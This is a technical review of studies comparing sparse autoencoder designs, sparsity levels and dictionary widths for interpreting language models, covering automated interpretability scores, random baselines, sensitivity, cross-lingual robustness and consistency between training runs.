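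If every active latent has the same effect, $r$ is 1. If four latents are active, and one accounts for 97% of the total effect and the others for 1% each, $r$ is about 0.30.

In every design, the effects became more evenly spread as L0 rose, most of all in TopK SAEs. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs were nearly identical on this measure, except in one layer. So at a high L0, someone using a TopK SAE may have to read more latents to account for a prediction, even if each latent is as easy to understand as one from a JumpReLU SAE. The researchers warn against judging the quality of the latents from these results.

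### Anthropic's comparison

Lindsey and colleagues compared six SAE variants in August 2024, using a medium-sized model and about 260,000 latents. They wanted to know whether the newer designs, which had a better trade-off between fidelity and L0, also had clearer latents. A design could have a lower L0 just because its training targets L0 more directly.

They applied the main idea from each design to their own training setup instead of copying the original recipes. This keeps the rest of the training the same but could put a design at a disadvantage if it needs different settings.

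The newer designs did better than the standard ReLU SAE. The differences among the newer designs were small, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from them because the tests are probably too imprecise to separate such similar designs. They suggest choosing among the newer designs on other grounds, such as ease of use.

The team chose the sort test on random pairs of latents and both versions of the contrastive test because their scores tracked the loss of standard SAEs. These tests therefore can't provide independent evidence that a lower loss means clearer latents.

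But the team selected the tests using only standard SAEs, which did not guarantee that other designs would score well. The win over ReLU is therefore evidence for the newer designs, though weaker than if the team had chosen the tests without looking at the loss. The researchers also treat the win as validation of their tests, so they are using the same result to support both the designs and the method of judging them.

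The lack of a difference among the newer designs is harder to interpret. One of the discarded measures might have shown a difference between them, especially if it was sensitive to something the loss doesn't measure. The sort test is also easier with random pairs.

### Better latents or just fewer of them?

The Anthropic comparison matched SAEs on reconstruction error rather than L0 (the average number of active latents). This affects the comparison because ReLU SAEs need more active latents to reach the same fidelity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* found that a gated SAE needed only half as many as a ReLU SAE at many of the places it tested in the model.

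Sparser SAEs usually score higher on automated tests, so the ReLU SAE may have scored lower because more of its latents were active. If so, a ReLU SAE and a gated SAE with the same L0 could have equally interpretable latents, and the gated SAE's only advantage would be that it reconstructs activations better.

This distinction makes little difference to someone who needs a certain level of fidelity, because the newer design still gives clearer latents at that level. It matters when asking whether the encoder itself makes latents clearer. The weak false positives of ReLU SAEs could also have contributed, since one version of the contrastive test counts weak activations as much as strong ones. But the reported conclusion also covers the version that gives strong activations more weight, where false positives should affect the score less.

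### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues compared designs across a range of L0 values, so readers can check whether ReLU still does worse at equal sparsity. They tested ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, plus P-anneal, whose sparsity penalty gradually changes during training from L1 towards a count of active latents.

In their March 2025 summary, Karvonen and colleagues write that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, gated and JumpReLU SAEs are often hard to tell apart on the benchmark's eight measures. ReLU SAEs did worse than the other designs on five of them (loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation), which don't include automated interpretability.

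This fits the idea that ReLU did worse in Anthropic's comparison mainly because of its higher L0. Another explanation is that SAEBench's automated test favors texts that strongly activate a latent, so it would probably miss most of the loss in interpretability that weak false positives cause in ReLU latents.

Sampling error when comparing two SAEs is at most about 3 points, or about a tenth of the test's useful range. If two designs are hard to tell apart on this test, their average scores probably differ only modestly, but the share of latents above a given pass mark could still differ by several points.

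The amount of training can also affect how the encoder designs rank. In the December 2024 results, TopK SAEs needed fewer training tokens than ReLU SAEs to reach the same automated score, so a short training run will make ReLU look worse than a long one would.

A change in the training method can reverse a ranking. When Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training, ReLU SAEs went from having less absorption than the newer designs to having the most of any design. A difference in absorption or interpretability scores between two designs in a single study could therefore be due to how well the researchers trained each one.

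### Where Matryoshka SAEs do better

Matryoshka SAEs differ most clearly from the rest, but their advantage is on other measures. With about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, they had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, and were best or nearly best on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs led other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

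Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. A researcher who chose a design by fidelity would therefore not have picked Matryoshka, which did best on most of the other tests.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappears at an L0 above 200 and is smaller in narrow dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, they had no advantage in spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such a small model doesn't represent concepts like professions well enough for the test to work.

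Matryoshka SAEs score best on tests that start from known concepts and check whether the SAE represents them completely and separately. This fits the design, whose main benefit is filling the gaps in general latents. These results don't show that a randomly chosen Matryoshka latent is easier to describe.

### Scoring latents by direction alone

Naihin and Stambler changed how the encoder calculates pre-activations, which the other designs leave unchanged. In an ordinary encoder, a latent's pre-activation depends on both the length of the activation vector and how well it aligns with the latent's direction. A longer vector therefore produces higher pre-activations for every latent it even roughly aligns with. But many language models rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so its original length has little effect on what the layers compute.

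Their encoder learns how much to use the length. Leaving out the decoder offset, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder direction $w$ is

$$s = e^{b}\, \lVert x \rVert^{a} \cos(x, w) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

If $a$ is 1, this is an ordinary encoder apart from an overall scale. If $a$ is 0, only direction matters.

Suppose one token's vector has a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.3 with the latent, and another's has a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.9. Ignoring the constants, their scores are 30 and 18 when $a = 1$, so the poorly aligned token ranks higher. When $a = 0.26$, the value the encoder learned, their scores are about 1.0 and 2.0, which reverses the ranking.

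Naihin and Stambler trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and 80 active per token on the open model Qwen3-8B. They tested the ordinary encoder, one with a single learned $a$ shared by all latents, and one with a separate learned $a$ for each latent. Claude Sonnet described 1,000 latents from each SAE, then predicted which new tokens each latent would fire on. A latent passed if at least 50% of the predictions were right.

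| Encoder | Pass rate | Pass rate, least frequent latents | Pass rate, most frequent latents | Accuracy of the best single latent for a known concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% | 66.7% |
| One $a$ for all latents | 21.3% | 24.3% | 18.0% | 80.8% |
| Separate $a$ for each latent | 19.2% | 23.5% | 14.3% | 81.3% |

The overall pass rates are indistinguishable because samples of this size have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. But the new encoders were 14 points better at identifying known concepts, such as the language of a text. Two dictionaries can have the same share of interpretable latents but differ a lot in which concepts those latents cover.

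The researchers checked this by restricting two of the dictionaries, one with the ordinary encoder and one with a separate $a$ for each latent, to 8,661 latents they had in common. The gap in concept accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2. Most of the gap had come from the other latents, which in the ordinary SAE fired mainly on tokens with long activation vectors, whatever the tokens were about.

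The 20% share of interpretable latents applies to one experiment, not to BatchTopK SAEs generally. Other experiments in the same paper, with different scoring rules, layers and amounts of training, gave rates of around 40% and 80%. In each case, the rates for the two encoders were within 3 points of each other.

It is also unclear what pool Naihin and Stambler drew the 1,000 latents from, because they give the number of alive latents in these SAEs as 17,300 to 18,700 in one place and at least 50,000 in another. They couldn't include JumpReLU or gated SAEs because they failed to get L0 anywhere near 80 in short training runs.

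### L0 mattered more than the encoder

Naihin and Stambler repeated the test at five levels of sparsity, with less training and 200 latents per SAE. In these tests, the new encoder had a separate $a$ for each latent.

| Active latents per token | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, ordinary encoder | 53.0% | 39.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| Pass rate, new encoder | 49.5% | 44.0% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 21.5% |

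The two encoders' pass rates never differ by more than 5 points, which is within the margin of error of 8 to 10 points, and neither encoder is consistently ahead. Raising the number of active latents from 10 to 160 lowers the pass rate by 28 points for one encoder and 35 for the other.

These results make it more plausible that ReLU did poorly at equal fidelity because of differences in L0. With the ordinary encoder, cutting the number of active latents from 160 to 80 nearly doubled the pass rate. A new design that allowed the same cut without losing fidelity could appear to have much clearer latents even if the encoder did not otherwise improve them. Some of the effect of L0 may still come from rare latents being easier to label.

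Comparisons like this can easily mislead when the sample is small. In a smaller pilot with 200 latents per SAE, the new encoder seemed to do better on rare latents, but the difference disappeared with 1,000 latents per SAE.

An encoder can also change the number of interpretable latents with little effect on the rate among live latents. In another experiment, Naihin and Stambler left out the extra loss that revives dead latents. The ordinary SAE kept 3,529 latents alive, of which 82% (about 2,900) passed as interpretable. A related version of the new encoder kept 16,332 alive, of which 80% (about 13,100) passed. With the extra loss included, as in most TopK training, both kinds of SAE have few dead latents and this advantage largely disappears.

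### A design that scores worse

Similar scores carry some information because automated tests can detect differences between designs. Cao and colleagues found one design that scored lower when they compared TopK, Matryoshka, Tree and Matching Pursuit SAEs on GPT-2 small. Most of the SAEs had about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its active latents in sequence, each time choosing the latent that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained.

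The Tree SAE matched the Matryoshka SAE on automated interpretability. TopK was competitive, though slightly worse at an L0 of 80. Matching Pursuit scored lowest, and its score fell further as more latents became active, but it had the best reconstruction of the four.

So these tests can detect a bad design, at least when the difference is big enough, which makes the similar scores of gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs somewhat more informative. The result also confirms that higher fidelity doesn't guarantee clearer latents.

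The result doesn't show exactly why Matching Pursuit did worse. One possibility is that its later latents describe what the earlier ones failed to capture, which would make it harder to use a description to predict when they fire.

### Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more high-frequency latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) than gated SAEs. This is the clearest difference between gated SAEs and the other two newer designs, but it involves very few latents. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these latents as TopK SAEs or fewer, and the number drops close to zero for both when the SAEs are very sparse.

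Whether gated SAEs have fewer frequent latents than other designs depends on the cut-off for "frequent". At an L0 of about 70, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have a small separate group of very frequent latents that gated SAEs lack, but gated SAEs have more latents that fire on 1% to 10% of tokens. If the cut-off is 1%, gated SAEs have about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 is relatively high.

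Even in the densest SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of latents activate on more than 10% of tokens, which is at most 78 latents in a dictionary of 131,072. People rated 270 latents from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in this study. On average, a sample of that size would include fewer than 0.2 of these high-frequency latents, so the raters probably saw none.

High-frequency latents can hardly affect a rate that counts every latent equally. If 70% of ordinary latents are interpretable and no high-frequency latents are, including the full 0.06% that are high-frequency lowers the overall rate from 70% to 69.96%.

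High-frequency latents matter much more to someone reading the SAE's output than they do in a random sample of latents. If 78 latents each fire on 10% of tokens, they supply 7.8% of all firings at an L0 of 100. If none of them is interpretable and 70% of the other firings come from interpretable latents, the interpretable share of all firings is 64.5%. A gated SAE with no high-frequency latents would be 5.5 points better by this measure, but only 0.04 points better in a random sample.

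### Are high-frequency latents meaningless?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that high-frequency JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable than others, though their interpretability improves in sparser SAEs. The researchers don't give separate ratings for these latents, so it's hard to know how large the difference is.

Naihin and Stambler also found that frequent latents passed less often. Averaged over their three encoders, about 16% of the most frequent latents passed, compared with 23% of the least frequent. But the frequency groups are broad, and most latents in the top group may fire on far fewer than 10% of tokens.

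*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that dense latents reflect something real in the model. One type points along the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Cao and colleagues found a latent of this type in one of their Tree SAEs. It fired on about 20% of tokens, and they couldn't find any meaning in those tokens, which they say matches what Sun and colleagues observed.

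The two views are compatible, because a latent can represent something the model uses even if nobody can work out what it is from a list of examples. Suppose a latent tracked how far into a document each token was. It would fire on all kinds of words, so a judge who saw only short excerpts would call it meaningless, but might understand it immediately if shown each token's position.

High-frequency latents also seem to help reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think it should be possible to change the JumpReLU loss to discourage them, but suspect this could lower fidelity to about the level of gated SAEs. If they are right, part of JumpReLU's fidelity advantage over gated SAEs comes from latents people find hard to interpret.

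The number of these latents may also depend on training. Anthropic had earlier seen many uninterpretable high-frequency latents in SAEs trained with a *tanh penalty*, an alternative to L1 that levels off for strong activations. After Anthropic changed its training method, Lindsey and colleagues found about as many high-frequency latents in these SAEs as in other designs, and the latents were roughly as interpretable. The researchers suspect the new training method was responsible but didn't test which change made the difference.

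Each dictionary has fewer than 80 of these latents, so researchers could determine how interpretable they are by rating all of them instead of a random sample.

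## Whether the scores can be trusted to compare settings

When one SAE gets a higher automated score than another, it is tempting to conclude that its width, L0 or encoder is better. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. An SAE can't get a high score without finding something the language model learned.
2. The score an SAE would get by chance is the same at both settings.
3. A latent that passes the test fires whenever its concept is present.
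4. Its description stays accurate on new kinds of text.
5. The latents are clearer than the model's own neurons.
6. Training the SAE again would give about the same latents.

All six are at least partly false. The failures involving chance and missed cases matter most for comparing settings, because both make wide dictionaries look better than they are.

### Random SAEs and random language models

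Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, as a baseline for their automated comparison of encoders. Each of its latents fired when the activation vector pointed far enough along a random direction. Gemini's explanations predicted these latents much worse than those of trained SAEs, but the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was still clearly above zero.

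This isn't very surprising. The language model itself was trained, so similar texts produce similar activations, and even a random direction tends to pick out texts with something in common. Reusing the same texts for scoring probably helped too.

If a random SAE scores above zero, the relative difference between two designs depends on whether that score is subtracted first. For example, if a random SAE scored 0.2 and two designs scored 0.5 and 0.6, the better design would be ahead by 20% before subtracting the random score and by 33% after. The random baseline covers one design at one place in the model, so it doesn't show whether the random score changes with L0 or the encoder.

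Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse, training the SAEs but randomizing the language model. They used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
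- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears, so "cat" never looks the same twice

Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and was scored on the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version scored more clearly above the randomized one in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

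The dictionaries also grew with the models, from about 33,000 latents for the smallest to 262,000 for the largest, because each was 64 times as wide as the activation vector. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, and Heap and colleagues suspect the reason is that latents in wider SAEs are more specific. If they are right, some of the rise in scores with width could occur even if the language model had learned nothing.

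### Why a random network has interpretable latents

Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent most of the time. Suppose a token's input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of properties that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which contains the same sparse list $z$ with new directions. An SAE can then find a latent for "cat" because the random layer hasn't destroyed the information about which token it received. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments these didn't remove the sparse structure, and random networks sometimes seemed to make their inputs sparser.

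Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$, using the examples that activate it most, and then the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models, it was usually lower and didn't rise this way.

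Many latents from random models therefore seem to detect particular words. If such a latent is described as "the word 'cat'", the description is correct and its high score is justified, but a reader could learn the same thing from the text alone.

One reply is that the test is working properly, because a random network does pass on information about its input, and an SAE that finds this information is interpreting the network correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and say their results don't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They also mention work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the way that words are.

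I find this reply convincing as a defense of SAEs, but it doesn't justify using the scores to compare settings. If widening a dictionary or lowering L0 produces more single-word latents, the average score will rise even if the SAE reveals no more about what the model learned. Reporting entropy alongside the score would help detect this.

### Wider dictionaries get luckier

The chance level can depend on width. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds that people had already labeled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and photographs of everyday scenes already labeled for 80 kinds of object. For each concept, they looked for the single latent, or the group of up to three latents,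 whose firings best matched the labels.

The same search found steadily better matches in wider SAEs even when their weights were random, on both sets of photographs and both models. Suppose a random latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given concept fairly well. The chance that a dictionary contains at least one such latent is then 12% with 128 latents and 98% with 4,096.

Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE from that of a trained SAE of the same width, which can reverse a trend. For example, if the trained score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 as width increases, but the untrained score rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the benefit of training falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

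With this correction, the best width differed between designs. On the bird photographs with CLIP, matching with groups of latents worked best at 256 latents for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096.

A match could still be a coincidence of the photographs. One "sports ball" latent, for example, seemed to respond to tennis in general, including a picture with no visible ball. To check for this, the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose plain breast becomes spotted. They then calculated

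$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the latents for the added attribute are on, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "plain" latents switch off in 40% and on in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the score is 0.8.

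SAEs with random weights scored close to zero on this test. With CLIP, the score of TopK SAEs on birds peaked at a small width and then fell sharply, even as their matches with the labels improved. On everyday scenes, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU did worse at the largest widths. The declines were mostly milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs kept improving on birds. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

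I wouldn't apply that recommendation to language models, whose SAEs use much larger dictionaries. On the bird photographs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also got worse at reconstructing new images as their dictionaries grew, so the wide ones may have overfitted.

The search picks the best latents in a dictionary, so a wider dictionary gives it more chances to find a high score by luck. This problem applies most directly to tests that also pick the best latents, such as sparse probing. An average over randomly drawn latents doesn't benefit from having more candidates, but it can still be inflated because an uninformed judge can score well more easily when latents fire rarely. The rising scores on language models haven't been corrected for this. Scoring untrained SAEs with the same widths and firing rates would show how much of the rise remains after this correction.

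### Latents that miss their own concept

Most automated tests reveal little about sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues point out that sensitivity is hard to measure partly because a latent may stand for something narrower than its description, and so seem to miss cases that were never part of its concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving out the description:

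1. Collect 15 short texts on which the latent fires, ten of them with the strongest activations and five drawn in proportion to activation.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts like them.
3. Count the share of new texts on which the latent fires.

For the latent that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop", a language model given the description "the word 'stop'" would write many texts that shouldn't activate it. A model given the examples has a better chance of noticing the pattern. In early trials, adding descriptions made latents fire on fewer of the new texts.

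A latent could also get a low score because GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad imitations. Tian and colleagues checked this by mixing 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latents with real activating texts and unrelated ones. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. So most of the failed texts seem to be good imitations that should have activated their latents.

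On Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, sensitivity fell with width:

| Width | Average sensitivity | Latents excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|
| About 65,000 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 51% |
| About 1 million | 0.85 to 0.87 | 79% |

The share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven designs from the SAEBench collection, at an L0 of about 80. Automated scores rose with width in these same collections, so whether wider dictionaries look better depends on the measure.

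Automated scores tend to be higher in SAEs with lower L0, but at a fixed width Tian and colleagues found better sensitivity in SAEs with higher L0. On Gemma Scope, both the width and L0 trends remained after they controlled for how often latents fire.

Clean feature splitting shouldn't cause this decline in sensitivity. If a day-of-the-week latent splits into seven, GPT-4.1-mini sees only examples about Monday for the Monday latent and writes new texts about Monday, which should activate it. The decline suggests that wide dictionaries have more latents whose limits are hard to infer from their examples. Absorption would produce such latents, since the examples for a "starts with S" latent don't show that it fails to activate on "short".

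But absorption probably isn't the whole explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs also lost sensitivity as they grew, even though their absorption barely gets worse with width. The results are too noisy to rank most designs, although ReLU SAEs did worst on Gemma-2-2B and were among the worst on Pythia-160M.

### How much does sensitivity change the rate?

The problem is fairly small for a typical latent that passes the automated test. Tian and colleagues examined one Gemma Scope SAE with about 1 million latents and an L0 of 107. Of the 2,061 latents they could test, 1,347 had an automated score of at least 0.9, giving an interpretable-latent rate of 65%. Only 82 of those fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Requiring latents to also fire on more than half of the texts would lower the rate to 61%.

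The correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24, so neither can replace the other. Latents with high sensitivity and a low automated score often looked interpretable on inspection, which suggests that some of the disagreement is noise in the automated score.

The exclusions are a bigger concern. The researchers left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. They also left out latents that often stopped firing when the text was cut to a short excerpt, which removes those that depend on a long context. At a width of 1 million, only 21% of latents remained. If their average sensitivity is 0.86, the average for all sampled latents could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97, depending on how sensitive the excluded ones are. The decline in sensitivity with width is therefore well supported for fairly common latents that need little context, but whether it holds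 for the rest is unknown.

### Descriptions on new text

Text that imitates a latent's examples isn't a very demanding test of the latent's description. A description of a concept should also hold when the same meaning appears in another language. The best-known latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge, does well on this test, although Templeton and colleagues had chosen it as a showcase. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.

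Karne tested a broader set of latents, those whose descriptions refer to content. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other exactly. The table gives the share of cases in which a latent failed to fire on text with the same meaning.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
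| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the deeper layer, changing the alphabet alone raises the miss rate by 9 points. The order of the languages matches how common they are online. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian is written more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic.

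Choosing latents that fired on the English and Russian versions makes those two languages look somewhat better. It can't explain the difference between the Serbian scripts, since neither script was used to choose the latents. Descriptions by Claude and by Gemini gave almost the same results, which suggests that the problem comes from the latents rather than the model describing them.

Karne's results cover only one width, so they can't show which setting gives the most reliable descriptions. They do show that a description can be accurate on its own examples and still fail badly on others. A wider dictionary might make this worse by giving the Cyrillic version its own latent, which would fire in place of the general one. Karne suggests that a different latent may fire instead in these cases but didn't test it.

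### Neurons as a floor

In 2024, randomly chosen latents from Claude 3 Sonnet were rated clearly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons, but late-2026 work by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggests that neurons are less polysemantic than many researchers had assumed.

These findings can all be true, because the researchers tested different things in different models. For example, a neuron that is strongly positive on French and strongly negative on computer code will seem to mix two unrelated subjects if its largest activations of either sign are read together, but will look like two clear units if positive and negative activations are treated separately, as Cammarata does. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, which could be consistent even if the texts that activate it look miscellaneous. Because the tests differ, Cammarata's estimate of 90% doesn't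 mean that neurons are more interpretable than latents with a pass rate of 65%.

Comparisons between SAEs and neurons also depend on which values represent the neurons. An MLP layer first calculates its neurons' activations, then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were often wrong to use entries of the output vector as the neuron baseline, because each entry already mixes many neurons.

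They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, by finding which units make the model continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They kept a small set of units, the *circuit*, and set all the others to their average values. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb and $\varnothing$ means that every unit is at its average. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0 with neither, the faithfulness is 0.95.

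Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output entries. With a better method of choosing the units, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, which matched SAE latents. So explaining a behavior may not take fewer SAE latents than neurons, at least for simple grammar. This experiment doesn't test whether a randomly chosen neuron is easy to describe.

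A fair comparison of neurons and latents would use the same judge and texts for both, and score each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It would also need a threshold for counting a neuron as on, because neurons in many current models are slightly active on almost every token. Without a threshold, detection tests would favor latents just because they are usually off.

A higher baseline pass rate for neurons wouldn't change which SAE setting is best, because all SAEs on the same layer share that baseline. But the choice of setting would matter less. If neurons passed 60% of the time, SAEs with pass rates of 61% and 65% would both take a lot of work for a small gain over neurons.

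### Would a second run find the same latents?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure how similar two SAEs trained with identical settings are by pairing each latent in one with a latent in the other:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(d_i, d'_{\text{pair}(i)})\right|$$

The result is 1 if the second run finds the same directions in a different order.

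The researchers trained seven SAE designs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, three times each. TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent, with TopK scoring about 0.80. ReLU SAEs were less consistent, partly because they had more latents that almost never fired. For each design, the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so the designs weren't matched on L0.

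The score of 0.80 is well above the roughly 0.15 expected by chance in a model of this size. It also seems to reflect meaning. When a language model rated how similar the two latents' descriptions were, the 83% of TopK pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs with a similarity below 0.2 got about 2.

An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents reappear, so it can't be compared directly with the 30% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in common between runs. The two studies also used different models and widths.

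Rare latents are the least consistent, which is bad news for wide dictionaries. These are the results for TopK:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 27,000 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 27,000 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

At a fixed L0, widening a dictionary shifts latents towards lower frequencies, which are higher up this table. But the pattern in the table doesn't prove that width lowers consistency, because a rare latent in a narrow dictionary may differ from an equally rare one in a wide dictionary.

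Song and colleagues varied width directly only on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts:

| True concepts | Latents | Similarity to the true concepts | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Runs become less alike when a dictionary has too many latents, because several can fit the same concept and each run keeps a different selection. This also happens when there are too few, because each run has to leave most concepts out or blend them. A single dictionary can have both problems, with more latents than it needs for common subjects and too few for rare ones. Setting L0 too high or too low also made the runs less alike.

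Scores on small artificial examples also need to be compared with chance. In the simplest experiment, with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, the TopK SAE recovered the concepts with a similarity of 0.97 and the ReLU SAE with 0.63. But in so few dimensions, 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE did barely better than chance.

The share of interpretable latents can be stable even when the latents themselves differ between training runs. Two runs could find mostly different latents and still each have 65% that pass. Latents that reappear across runs also aren't always more interpretable. In the protein model that Jedryszek and Crook studied, they were no more interpretable than others that fired equally often. Comparing settings requires knowing how much the share varies across runs. If retraining the same SAE changes its share by 3 points, a 3-point gap between two encoders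 trained once each could easily be due to the starting weights, even with thousands of latents scored from each.
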